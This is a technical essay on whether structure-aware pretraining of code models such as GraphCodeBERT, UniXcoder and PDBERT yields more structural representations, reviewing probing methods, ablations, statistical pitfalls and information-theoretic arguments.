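2. Draw 4,000 functions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
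3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the range excludes zero, the choice of test functions is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

Pairing the scores by function reduces the standard error because some functions are hard for every model. Suppose the F1 for a single function has a standard deviation of 0.15 in each model, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9. The differences *d<sub>i</sub>* then have a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or 0.067, and their average has a standard error of 0.067/√4,000, or about 0.0011, compared with 0.0034 without pairing. Under these assumptions, GraphCodeBERT's lead in Python is about three standard errors with pairing and less than one without it. Its lead in JavaScript would be too small to distinguish from noise either way.

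Functions from the same project resemble each other, so sampling them one at a time makes the range too narrow. Sampling whole projects would correct this.

The bootstrap leaves the two checkpoints fixed, however, and this is its main limit. For two independent pretraining runs, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

2σ² + *s*²/*n*,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, *s* the standard deviation of the differences *d<sub>i</sub>*, and *n* the number of test functions. The bootstrap estimates only the second term. A test set of a million functions would make that term almost vanish and leave the first unchanged. Nor can it distinguish structure from extra training, since a gap caused entirely by extra training would be just as consistent across functions. What it can establish is that one released checkpoint scores higher than another on functions like those in the test set.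 That is useful to someone choosing a model to download, but it doesn't settle what caused the difference.

The same applies to most significance tests in this field. Guo and colleagues report that GraphCodeBERT's lead in code search was significant at *p* < 0.01 in a t-test. They don't mention pretraining the model more than once, so the test presumably covers variation between queries or fine-tuning runs.

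### Memorising and learning speed

Even if the models were perfectly matched, a probe's score would still be difficult to interpret. One difficulty is memorisation by the probe, which Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks. For code, a control task could assign each distinct token a random position in the syntax tree and use that position wherever the token occurs. If GraphCodeBERT beat CodeBERT by as much on the random positions as on the real ones, its lead would probably come from vectors that preserve token identity better.

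Neither AST-Probe nor *INSPECT* reports a control task. AST-Probe instead compares the trained models with an untrained network. The large gap between them is good evidence that the probe cannot build a tree from just any vectors, but it is much weaker evidence about a gap of 0.003 between two trained models. The untrained network also uses CodeBERT's token vectors, and AST-Probe gives no such baseline for GraphCodeBERT, whose token vectors may have changed during its further training. Some of GraphCodeBERT's lead could therefore already exist before the first layer.

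*INSPECT* has one task with a similar safeguard. The probe must classify keywords and symbols by category, and no token in the test set appears in the training set, so memorising tokens doesn't help. For example, a probe trained on `int` and `double` as primitive types might be tested on `float`. On this task, CodeBERT beat GraphCodeBERT by 5.6 points.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how quickly a probe learns as well as how well it ends up. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the model's vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block there is no trained probe, so each label costs log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block.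 With *t<sub>k</sub>* labels sent after block *k*, the total is

*L* = *t*<sub>1</sub> log₂ *K* − Σ<sub>*k*≥1</sub> log₂ *p<sub>k</sub>*(labels in block *k* + 1 | vectors),

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *k* blocks. A shorter total means that the property is easier to extract.

In an example with 10,000 pairs of tokens and three possible data-flow labels, encoding the first 1,000 labels takes 1,585 bits. If the probe on model A then uses 0.5 bits for each of the remaining 9,000 labels, the total is 6,085 bits. If the probe on model B uses 1 bit per label up to the 5,000th and 0.5 after that, the total is 8,085 bits. Both probes end up equally good, so their final accuracy could be identical, but the labels are much easier to learn from model A.

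Voita and Titov found that description length distinguished real labels from random ones more clearly than accuracy did, and that it depended less on the probe's settings. It still depends on the type of probe, and it can't correct for one model having had more training than another.

The main comparisons of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT report accuracy, F1 or correlation rather than description length. Karmakar and Robbes came closest to measuring description length in a side experiment, where they trained their probes on 1,000 examples as well as 10,000. The larger set raised accuracy by nearly 5 points on average, and GraphCodeBERT gained the most. Its scores therefore depend more on a large training set than the other models' scores do, and a measure that rewards learning from few examples might reduce its leads.

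### Information that is present but hard to reach

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A model computes its vectors from the text, so the vectors cannot contain more information about the text's structure than the text itself does. They argued that to measure how much information the vectors hold, researchers should use the most powerful probe available, but that the result will reveal little about what the model has learned.

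The objection is even stronger for code than for English. English sentences can be ambiguous, but a parser computes the syntax tree of a program from its text with no uncertainty, so

information about the tree in the vectors ≤ information about the tree in the text = all of it.

Every model, even an untrained one, reaches this maximum unless its layers give two different programs identical vectors. In this sense CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT encode the same amount of syntax, so "more structural" cannot mean "containing more information about structure".

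The best reply is to accept this and say that probing measures how easily a limited predictor can extract the structure. That is still worth knowing, because a model's later layers are limited predictors too. But every result then depends on the choice of probe. One model could score higher than another with a linear probe and lower with a nonlinear one, and both results would be correct. A claim that GraphCodeBERT's representations are more structural therefore needs support from probes of several sizes. Troshin and Chirkova also tried a three-layer network and got similar results, while Hernández López and colleagues varied the number of dimensions available to their probe. *INSPECT* used only linear probes.

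### Information that is present but unused

A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so a full comparison needs an intervention such as amnesic probing. Researchers would remove data-flow information from both models and compare how much their predictions worsen. They would also need to remove the same number of random directions as a control, since any deletion may worsen predictions. Even then, a linear method could miss data-flow information that GraphCodeBERT encodes nonlinearly, leaving its predictions intact even if they depend on that information.

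The probing comparisons of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT read the models' vectors without altering them. Changing the input code is easier than altering the vectors, and Weissberg and colleagues did this for vulnerability detection. Guo and colleagues give a single example for GraphCodeBERT. A function computes the sum of an array as `a` and the mean as `b`, then returns `a`, and the model estimates the probability that the comment "Return sum value of an array" is correct. When they changed the last line to `return b`, the estimate fell from 0.66 to 0.46, just below the threshold of 0.5. The estimate from a version of the model without data flow barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.86. This is the right kind of test, but one example chosen by the model's developers is very little evidence.

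### Requirements of a fair comparison

The simplest fair test would copy CodeBERT's weights into two new runs and give only one of them the true data-flow graph. The runs would share:

- the functions, their order and the tokens hidden in each one;
- the number of steps, the batch size and the learning rate;
- the tokenizer, the architecture and the masked language modelling task.

The control run needs something in place of the graph, because otherwise the runs would also differ in input length, attention mask and number of training tasks. One option is to keep the nodes and the two extra tasks but connect the nodes at random. Another is to link each variable to the previous occurrence of the same name, which requires no analysis of the program. If the true graph did no better than these name-based links, GraphCodeBERT's gain would come from matching names rather than from data flow.

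Syntax trees are harder to match because flattening them makes the input about 70% longer. Two runs can therefore be matched on the number of functions or the number of tokens, but not both. It would be safest to compare the models each way.

Each version also needs several runs with different seeds, and the analysis should count each run, rather than each function, as one observation. If σ were 0.003, detecting a true difference of 0.0032 with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 14 runs of each version. GraphCodeBERT's pretraining took 83 hours on 32 graphics processors, so 28 such runs would take about 97 days on the same hardware.

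Probing takes little compute compared with pretraining. Researchers should test both models on plain code from projects absent from either model's pretraining data, and choose layers and probe settings on separate data. Each model needs its own untrained and token-vector baselines, a control task and probes of more than one size. The tests should include at least one intervention and a property that the structural pretraining task did not target, such as control dependence.

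Smaller models would make the pretraining affordable. The result would apply most directly to small models, but it would at least be about the effect of structure-aware pretraining.

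## What happens when only the structural signal is changed?

No published experiment seems to meet every requirement of a fair comparison, but some come much closer than comparisons between released models. In most of these, the developers of a structure-aware model trained it again with part of the structure left out. The version with more structure usually does better, often by only a point or two. But these experiments nearly always measure performance on a task, such as finding code or detecting security flaws, and none fits a probe to the resulting representations.

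### GraphCodeBERT without its graph

Guo and colleagues removed parts of GraphCodeBERT and fine-tuned each version for code search. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, with their score for CodeBERT in the last column:

| Language | GraphCodeBERT | Without edge prediction | Without node alignment | Without data flow | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 0.703 | 0.701 | 0.685 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
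| JavaScript | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Go | 0.897 | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Python | 0.692 | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Java | 0.691 | 0.688 | 0.690 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| PHP | 0.649 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.628 | 0.628 |
| Average | 0.713 | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The last two columns agree to three decimal places in all six languages. Two separately trained models would almost never do this, so the version "without data flow" is probably CodeBERT itself. If so, it lacks GraphCodeBERT's extra training as well as its graph, and the gap of 0.020 can't be attributed to data flow alone. The version without data flow in the `return b` example may also have been CodeBERT, so the same doubt applies there.

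The versions that lack one training task are better controls, because they apparently keep the graph in the input and change nothing else. Leaving out edge prediction, the task most similar to a data-flow probe, lowers the average score by 0.006, and leaving out node alignment lowers it by 0.010. Both changes lower the score in every language, but the six scores for each version probably come from one pretraining run, so they aren't independent evidence. The table lacks the most useful control, a version of CodeBERT with the same number of extra training steps and no graph.

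Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PassSum*, removed a different confound. They were comparing methods for writing short descriptions of code, and they pretrained both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT again on the same functions. They also shortened the vectors in both models to 512 numbers. The released weights use 768, so neither model can simply have continued from them. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written description and has a maximum of 100:

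| Model | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 45.33 | 33.46 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 46.03 | 33.89 |

GraphCodeBERT therefore keeps a small lead when the data are the same. On a second collection covering six languages, it led in four, tied in Ruby and trailed by 0.1 in PHP. The two models still had different training tasks, and Niu and colleagues don't say whether GraphCodeBERT again had a second round of training on top of CodeBERT's.

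The PassSum model receives the code together with the path from the root of the syntax tree to each leaf. Without any pretraining, removing these paths lowered its BLEU score by 4.9 points in Java and 2.3 in Python. This effect is much larger than GraphCodeBERT's lead, but it comes from changing the input, so it is not evidence about what pretraining adds. Each path also repeats a name from the code, so the drop may not be due to structure alone.

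### The cost of adding a tree

Adding structure to the input can hurt performance, as Guo and colleagues found when they replaced data flow with syntax trees. One version listed the tree's nodes in pre-order, and another let each node attend only to the nodes below it. On Ruby validation data, both versions did worse than a model with no structure on inputs shorter than about 128 tokens. GraphCodeBERT's data flow helped at every length they tried.

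They attribute the difference to the size and depth of syntax trees. Limited input length is probably part of the reason, because each tree node takes a place that a source token could have had. UniXcoder's flattened trees, for example, make the input 70% longer on average, so an input of 128 items would hold only about 75 source tokens. The trees in the Ruby test may have been more compact. Either way, the result may come more from cutting off code than from adding structure. Ruby is also the smallest of the six datasets, with about 25,000 training examples.

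### UniXcoder with and without trees

UniXcoder avoids this cost because it gets plain code after pretraining. In the UniXcoder paper, Guo and colleagues compare the finished model with a version that never received trees:

| Task | With trees | Without trees |
|---|---|---|
| Code search, six languages | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Code search, variable and function names normalised | 41.3 | 40.3 |
| Code search, real web queries | 70.1 | 68.7 |
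| Finding C/C++ programs that solve the same problem | 90.52 | 88.74 |
| Deciding whether two functions do the same thing | 95.2 | 95.0 |
| Finding equivalent functions, no fine-tuning | 20.45 | 17.06 |
| Describing code | 19.30 | 19.33 |
| Writing code from a description | 22.60 | 22.60 |
| Completing a line of Python | 43.12 | 42.56 |
| Completing a line of Java | 32.90 | 32.63 |

(The measures differ from row to row, but all have a maximum of 100.)

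They conclude that trees help with understanding code but not with generating it. The gains are small for most tasks, and in ordinary Python code search the version without trees scored slightly higher (72.3 against 72.0).

The versions of UniXcoder with and without trees share an architecture and the other training tasks. Since trees appear only in the last stage of pretraining, both versions could have started that stage from the same weights, though the paper doesn't state whether they did. They can't have matched in both training steps and tokens, because adding trees makes half the inputs about 70% longer. Over the same number of functions, the version with trees would process roughly a third more tokens.

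The test without fine-tuning is the most relevant to representations, because it compares the average vectors of functions exactly as pretraining left them. It is also where trees help most. Splitting the scores by language makes the gain easier to interpret:

| Search | With trees | Without trees | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one language (average of 3) | 25.1 | 23.1 | 2.0 |
| Between two languages (average of 6) | 18.1 | 14.0 | 4.1 |

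A Java function and a Python function that solve the same problem may have little punctuation in common but share constructs such as loops and return statements. The symbols for these constructs could have helped UniXcoder give the two functions more similar vectors. That would be a benefit of the trees, but it wouldn't require the vectors to encode where each token sits in its tree. Two correct solutions to one problem can also have very different trees, and a model scores better on the test when its vectors don't reflect that difference.

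A depth-first listing of the tree is close to a damaged-structure control, because it keeps the names of the constructs but not the symbols that mark where they end. The score with this listing was 16.94, slightly below the score with no tree, while the score with a breadth-first listing was 18.39. This suggests that the names alone did not produce the gain. Leaving out the comments lowered the score to 12.81, a larger effect than leaving out the trees.

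### Predicting dependences from plain code

GraphCodeBERT learned to restore some missing edges with the rest of the graph in its input, whereas PDBERT has to find all the edges from the code. Liu, Tang and colleagues introduced PDBERT in *Pre-training by Predicting Program Dependencies for Vulnerability Analysis Tasks*. They started from CodeBERT's weights and continued training on 1.9 million C and C++ functions, combining masked language modelling with dependence prediction. The analysis tool Joern supplied the correct dependences.

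For control dependence, the model averages the final vectors of the tokens in each statement and passes the average through a small layer to get a vector *s<sub>i</sub>*. The probability that statement *j* depends on statement *i* is

*p<sub>ij</sub>* = σ(*s<sub>i</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*Ws<sub>j</sub>* + *b*),

where training adjusts the matrix *W* and the number *b*. Swapping *i* and *j* can change the result, so the task can teach the model that line 4 of the running example `f` depends on line 3 and not the other way round. GraphCodeBERT's dot product cannot express this.

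Data dependence uses a formula of the same kind for pairs of tokens. The difficulty is that hardly any pair has an edge. An input of 512 tokens has 262,144 ordered pairs, and a model could get a low loss by always predicting "no edge". Liu and colleagues therefore count the loss only for pairs of identifiers. In `f` this reduces 441 pairs to 100, six of which are true dependences if the parameters count as definitions. (Joern links the place where a variable gets its value to the places where the program uses it, so the edges inside `x = a` and `x = b` don't count.)

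They then tested the predictions on functions kept out of training. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Lines in the function | Control dependence | Data dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 99.91 | 97.59 |
| 11 to 20 | 99.82 | 96.35 |
| 21 to 30 | 99.44 | 95.28 |
| More than 30 | 99.23 | 94.31 |

Incomplete functions gave similar results. When the model received only the first 5 to 30 statements, it scored about 99 on control dependence and between 95 and 97 on data dependence.

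A network of CodeBERT's size can therefore compute nearly all of Joern's control dependences from text when training targets them. Ma and colleagues had found CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT weak on control dependence and proposed adding it to pretraining. But the scores don't show how much the new tasks added, because there is no version trained without them for comparison. There is also no simple baseline, such as a rule that finds the nearest enclosing condition. That rule would get many of these dependences right, because braces in C usually mark which statements an if statement controls.

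PDBERT makes its predictions with the output layers from pretraining. The network and those layers had adapted to each other, so the test also isn't a probe.

### Four versions of PDBERT

The PDBERT study does contain the nearest thing to matched runs. Liu and colleagues trained four versions with the same settings and different combinations of tasks, then fine-tuned each one to detect, classify and assess vulnerabilities. All four used masked language modelling:

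| Test | Released CodeBERT | Masking only | With control | With data | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, ReVeal (F1) | 44.27 | 44.65 | 45.93 | 47.42 | 48.38 |
| Detection, Big-Vul (F1) | 54.48 | 55.99 | 56.28 | 58.51 | 59.41 |
| Detection, Devign (accuracy) | 62.08 | 65.52 | 66.29 | 65.85 | 67.61 |
| Type of vulnerability (macro F1) | 51.91 | 54.49 | 56.51 | 56.93 | 57.96 |
| Severity, average of four ratings (macro F1) | 75.13 | 76.58 | 78.60 | 77.59 | 78.28 |

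Adding both dependence tasks to masking raised every score, by 1.7 to 3.7 points. The versions with and without these tasks appear to share their starting weights, data and architecture, so this is the best evidence so far that a structural training task can help by itself.

Further training with no structural task improved on CodeBERT by 0.4 to 3.4 points, as the first two columns of scores show. On Devign, this gain accounts for about three fifths of PDBERT's total lead over CodeBERT. Someone comparing only the two released models might have credited the whole lead to program dependences. The masking-only version also beat GraphCodeBERT on three of the five tests. CodeBERT had not been pretrained on C or C++, so extra training may have helped more here than it did for GraphCodeBERT, but the result makes the worry about GraphCodeBERT's second round of training much more concrete.

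The gains from the dependence tasks are not very precise. ReVeal's test set has only about 440 vulnerable functions, so an F1 near 45 has a standard error of roughly 2 points. The agreement among the five tests strengthens the evidence, but three of them use data from Big-Vul and all of them rely on the same four pretrained models. Each version was apparently pretrained only once, so a lucky run could raise several scores at once.

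Pretraining on control dependence alone gave the best results on severity, mainly because of one rating, the difficulty of carrying out an attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that this rating depends on the conditions under which vulnerable statements run. This plausibly links the training task to the result, but the result is for performance after fine-tuning, and they did not probe the four versions.

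### Hiding whole subtrees

Training can also use structure only to choose which tokens to hide for the model to restore. The model never receives a tree or has to predict one, so this signal is weaker than the definition of structure-aware pretraining used so far requires. Its advantage is that hiding tokens at random makes a natural control, because the architecture and the kind of input stay the same.

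*AST-T5* (Gong, Elhoushi and Cheung, 2024) applied this idea to an encoder–decoder model with 277 million parameters. Ordinary training of this kind hides short random spans. In `f`, it might hide `a : x`, which runs from the end of the condition into the start of the next assignment. AST-T5 is more likely to hide `b > a`, `x = b` or the whole if statement.

The procedure starts at the root of the tree with a quota of tokens to hide and a threshold θ drawn at random between 5 and 100. Each child with more than θ tokens gets a share of the quota in proportion to its size, and the procedure repeats inside that child. It shuffles the smaller children and applies the remaining quota to them one at a time. With θ = 20 and a quota of three tokens, it might hide all of `x = a`. With θ = 5, it divides the quota between different parts of `f`, so it is more likely to hide scattered tokens.

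AST-T5 also changes where long files are cut into chunks. The cost of a cut is the number of constructs that it splits. Cutting `f` between lines 2 and 3 splits two, the function and its body, while cutting after the `x` on line 4 splits five. The procedure finds the cheapest set of cuts with

*D*(*k*, *i*) = cost(*i*) + min<sub>*i*−*L* ≤ *j* < *i*</sub> *D*(*k* − 1, *j*),

where *D*(*k*, *i*) is the lowest total cost when chunk *k* ends at token *i*, and *L* is the maximum length of a chunk. In an example of 112 tokens, this lowers the number of splits from nine to three.

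After training on 524 billion tokens, AST-T5 beat CodeT5 by 2 points at fixing bugs and by 3 at translating between Java and C#, both measured by exact match. These margins don't isolate the effect of hiding subtrees, because CodeT5 differs in its data and training tasks. Gong and colleagues also ran controlled experiments and credited the improvements to their tree-aware training. They again measured performance on coding tasks.

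### The same idea in larger models

In *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code*, Gong, Cheung and colleagues (2025) directly compared structure-aware hiding with random hiding in decoder models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In fill-in-the-middle training, the model receives the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. For each size, the researchers trained models from scratch under the same conditions and changed only how they chose the gaps.

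Half of the structural gaps cover a single node of the syntax tree, and longer nodes are more likely to be chosen. For the other half, the procedure draws a random stretch of text and finds the smallest construct that contains it. It then hides the run of neighbouring children that best matches the stretch, measured by the length of their overlap divided by the total length they cover together. If the stretch began in line 2 of `f` and ended inside the if statement, the gap might be line 2, the if statement or both.

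The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. The smaller models trained on 500 billion tokens and the larger ones on 1 trillion:

| Test | 1B, no gaps | 1B, random gaps | 1B, subtree gaps | 8B, random gaps | 8B, subtree gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions, HumanEval+ | 15.9 | 11.6 | 15.9 | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| Writing functions, MBPP+ | 34.5 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
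| Filling in algorithms | 26.5 | 28.2 | 33.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| Filling in control flow | 31.0 | 36.1 | 41.2 | 56.5 | 61.7 |
| Filling in library calls | 48.1 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 62.9 | 70.3 |

Models trained with subtree gaps scored higher than models trained with random gaps in all ten comparisons, by 3.8 to 7.4 points. However, the three filling-in tests remove complete constructs, so they resemble training with subtree gaps more than training with random gaps.

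A test based on real changes to GitHub projects is less closely matched to either. Subtree training lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's average loss per character by 4.4% for newly added code but by only 0.8% for edited code. For the larger model, the reductions were 4.0% and 4.3%. (These percentages follow from the published perplexities.)

The advantage disappeared when the test used random gaps. The model with subtree training was slower to learn these and only caught up by the end, even though a tenth of its training gaps were random. Gong and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to how well the training gaps match the test gaps, an explanation that doesn't require the model to represent syntax any better.

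When writing whole functions, models trained with subtree gaps matched those given ordinary left-to-right training (the "no gaps" column) on HumanEval+ and solved about three more of the 371 problems in MBPP+. Subtree gaps therefore beat random gaps mostly because random gaps made the models worse at this task. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that beating ordinary training on these tests would have been the strongest evidence that syntax helps.

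### Hiding tokens linked by data flow

*SLICEFORMER* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses data flow to choose which spans to hide. Its task is program slicing, which means picking out the statements that can affect a given variable at a given line. If `f` had an extra line `y = 0`, the slice for the returned `x` would leave that line out.

The experiment continued pretraining CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters, on about a million Java and Python functions. The first task picks a variable and hides the variables that supply its value and those that receive it. If it picked the `x` on line 4 of `f`, it would hide the `b` on that line and the returned `x`. Half the time, it hides the entire statements instead. The second task trains the model to reorder statements that have no data flow between them.

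After fine-tuning, the model produced the exact slice for 92.20% of Java programs, compared with 87.24% for CodeT5+ without the extra steps. For Python, the figures were 83.15% and 77.24%. But these gains include the effect of constrained decoding, which blocks tokens absent from the original program and rejects some malformed output.

The rules may explain a large part of the improvement. Without the new pretraining, they raised the Java scores of two larger models, CodeLlama and Qwen3, by 3.1 and 2.6 points. With the older CodeT5, the rules and the pretraining together added only 2.3 points. He and colleagues still found that the data-flow spans were among the most important components when they removed components one at a time. But they did not train a version on the same functions with random spans, so the benefit could come from the additional pretraining rather than the choice of spans.

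Their results also include an existing slicing method run with either CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT. GraphCodeBERT produced exact slices more often in both Java (85.77% against 81.72%) and Python (61.25% against 56.32%). Slicing depends heavily on data flow, so GraphCodeBERT's lead of 4 to 5 points is expected from its training, but here too the two models differ in more than the graph.

### Why better task scores are not enough

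No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have probed representations from pretraining runs that differ only in their structural signal. Recent probing work mostly examines models that are already trained. For example, *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* fits a linear classifier to each layer of existing models. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that linear probes identify 24 syntactic constructs with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at every layer of a Qwen model. All 24 constructs have their own keywords, which makes the task easier, and the study does not compare the model with one trained with added structure.

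*ConceptCoder* (2026) teaches models of 3 to 8 billion parameters a set of code concepts and then fits linear probes for those concepts. But it teaches the concepts during fine-tuning, so the probes don't test the effect of structure in pretraining.

Task scores can't show whether a model encodes more structure, because a model can improve at a task without doing so. It might have practised filling the same kind of gap, as in the experiments with subtrees, or learned to match constructs across languages. Most of the scores also come from fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning can change the representations a great deal. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuning for code search removed about half of what pretraining had added to a probe's score on complexity.

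A model's representations can also become more structural without improving its score on a task. Trees did not improve UniXcoder's ability to write code from a description, but its vectors could still have changed in ways that this task didn't need. Similarly, a search for "return the larger value" can succeed because of a function's name, regardless of how well the model represents the function's branches.

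Researchers could find out by probing the four versions of PDBERT, using AST-Probe for syntax, which neither dependence task targets directly, and other probes for data and control dependence. If training on control dependence also improved the recovery of data flow or syntax trees, that would be evidence of a more general change than if it improved only the recovery of control dependence. Pretraining PDBERT took about 72 hours on four consumer graphics cards, so training all four versions five times each would take about 60 days on the same machine.

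## How much structure do models learn from text alone?

GraphCodeBERT's data-flow edges, UniXcoder's trees and the dependences that PDBERT learned to predict all came from tools that analyzed only the code. A text-only model gets the same code, so in principle it can infer the same structure. Recent probing studies suggest that text-only models learn a lot of structure, although their scores drop when a property depends on several steps of reasoning or when names in the code are misleading.

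### Why a tree adds no information

Let *T* be the text of a program and *S* its syntax tree. The entropy *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the tree in bits, and *H*(*S* | *T*) is the uncertainty that remains once the text is known. The mutual information between the two is

*I*(*S*; *T*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *T*).

Since a parser computes the tree from the text, *H*(*S* | *T*) = 0 and the tree adds nothing to the text. To see this, let *Y* be anything a model might have to predict about the program, such as whether it has a security flaw. Then

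*I*(*Y*; *T*, *S*) = *I*(*Y*; *T*) + *I*(*Y*; *S* | *T*),

and the last term cannot exceed *H*(*S* | *T*), which is zero. The same argument covers data-flow and dependence graphs when a tool computes them from the code alone.

The argument holds only if the model has the whole text, which it doesn't always. Without indentation, the two versions of the running example `f` have the same tokens but different trees. If both versions are equally likely, the tree supplies one bit that the tokens lack. Cutting off long functions has a similar effect. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, examined 5,480 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. In 27% of the pairs, the part that fits into a small model's input was the same in both versions, so only information from the rest of the function could distinguish them.

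Masked language modelling also hides part of the text, so the tree can add information. Suppose the `>` in `if b > a` is hidden and 16 operators are equally plausible, eight of them comparisons. The model has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty. If the input includes UniXcoder's symbols for a comparison, only the eight comparisons remain and the uncertainty falls to 3 bits. This may not improve what the model learns, since it no longer has to infer from the code that the hidden token is a comparison.

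### What a structural signal can still change

The argument also takes the parser's rules as given, whereas a network has to learn them. Let *R* stand for the rules. For a learner that doesn't know them yet, *H*(*S* | *T*) is greater than zero, and

*I*(*R*; *S* | *T*) = *H*(*S* | *T*) − *H*(*S* | *T*, *R*) = *H*(*S* | *T*).

The information this learner gains about the rules from a tree therefore equals its prior uncertainty about that tree. Working programs follow the rules, so the learner can also infer them from plain code, but less directly. Training on trees might so need fewer examples. The probing comparisons of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT can't show how many, because they test only finished checkpoints.

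A structural signal can also make the same information easier to extract. For example, the text of a Java program determines how deeply a statement is nested, which is the number of opening braces before the statement minus the number of closing ones. But the vector for a single token doesn't contain this count until the model's layers compute it. Text-only training rewards the model for computing it only as far as it helps to predict tokens. A loss for predicting depth rewards the model for computing it directly and, if the output layer is linear, for storing it in a form that a linear probe can recover.

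*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence from English that adding syntax makes representations more structural. The experiment added parse trees to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then used a structural probe to recover the grammatical links in 3,000 sentences. Adding the trees made the links easier to recover, mainly in the lower and upper layers. One comparison model was trained further without the trees, a control that the comparisons of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT lack. But English can be ambiguous, so the trees may also add information that the text doesn't contain.

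Finally, the same training task can strengthen structural information in one model and weaken it in another. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their two code models to infer types, without giving them any trees. RoCoder, the model with attention, became better at encoding the tree distance between nearby tokens, while CodeSSM became worse.

Losing syntactic detail may even be useful. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, syntax-tree node types are hardest to predict at layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 36 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Around those layers, a function's average vector changes little when its variables get random names, and solutions to the same problem in different languages have similar average vectors. This fits the idea that the middle layers represent what a program does more than how it is written. However, the study describes no comparison with unrelated functions, whose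 average vectors can also be quite similar.

### Punctuation, names and layout

In their probing study, Troshin and Chirkova found that punctuation was the most important surface cue to structure. They tested PLBART and the prose-trained BERT on code altered in one of three ways: replacing all punctuation with the word "MASK", replacing all keywords with "MASK", or renaming the identifiers `var1`, `var2` and so on. Masking punctuation lowered performance the most on every probe except the one that predicts a variable's name. Masking keywords made little difference, and renaming identifiers mainly affected the variable-name probe.

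The three changes remove different amounts of information about the tree. Troshin and Chirkova count operators as punctuation, so `a + b * c` and `a * b + c` both become `a MASK b MASK c`. The masked text no longer shows whether `b` and `c` are grouped, as in the first expression, or `a` and `b`, as in the second. With its keyword masked, `MASK (b > a) { x = b; }` could be an if statement or a while loop, but the tree has the same shape either way. After consistent renaming, the text still fully determines the tree's shape.

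Part of the effect may come from the number of tokens masked. In `f`, eight of the 21 tokens are punctuation or operators, and only three are keywords. The result also comes mostly from Java, where braces and semicolons mark the boundaries that Python marks with indentation and line breaks.

Punctuation also helps explain why models trained on prose do so well. BERT's scores depended on it too, and English uses brackets, commas and quotation marks to show which words belong together. RoBERTa could have learned from prose to match opening and closing brackets, which would help explain why its AST-Probe score is much closer to CodeBERT's than to the untrained network's. With punctuation masked, PLBART did about as well as BERT or worse. Much of what training on code adds may therefore be knowledge of how code uses punctuation, which any text-only code model can learn.

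Code models can rely on line breaks, even though these rarely affect the parse tree in C. When Li and colleagues removed them from the test functions, PDBERT's performance at detecting vulnerabilities fell by about 6.9%, even though it had learned to predict program dependences. Replacing all variable names and strings with placeholders lowered the average performance of the models they tested by only about 1%.

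### Types in untyped Python

Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, tested whether two text-only code models work out types that the code doesn't state. The models were SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters, and CodeLlama, with 7 billion. Both write code from left to right but can also fill gaps. Each test program defines two functions and calls one of them, with part of the function's name missing:

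```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

The missing letter has to be `a`, because `n` is an integer and has no length. A linear probe reads the model's vector at the gap and predicts the type of the argument `n`, the type of the result `y`, or which function belongs there. There are eight possible types, including lists. The type of `n` is clear from the number 30328, but the vector at the gap can contain it only if the network has moved that information from the assignment to the gap, along the kind of link that a data-flow edge records.

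The table gives selectivity in percentage points for probes trained and tested on untyped Python. In the "misleading names" columns, every variable and function has a name that suggests the wrong type.

| Property | Maximum | SantaCoder | SantaCoder, misleading names | CodeLlama | CodeLlama, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type | 87.5 | 85 | 76 | 84 | 61 |
| Result type | 87.5 | 40 | 32 | 44 | 32 |
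| Which function | 50 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 4 |

The control probes scored close to chance, so a score of 85 for argument type corresponds to an accuracy of about 97%. The result type is much harder to extract: accuracy is about 52% for SantaCoder and 56% for CodeLlama. It requires an extra step, because the network has to find the function that accepts the argument and then determine what that function returns. SantaCoder is barely above chance at choosing the function.

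When the Python code includes type annotations, selectivity for the result type rises to 79 for SantaCoder and 83 for CodeLlama. The annotations roughly double the score even though they can be worked out from the rest of the program. However, the annotation for `y` apparently comes just before the gap, so the probe may only be detecting a type that the model has just read.

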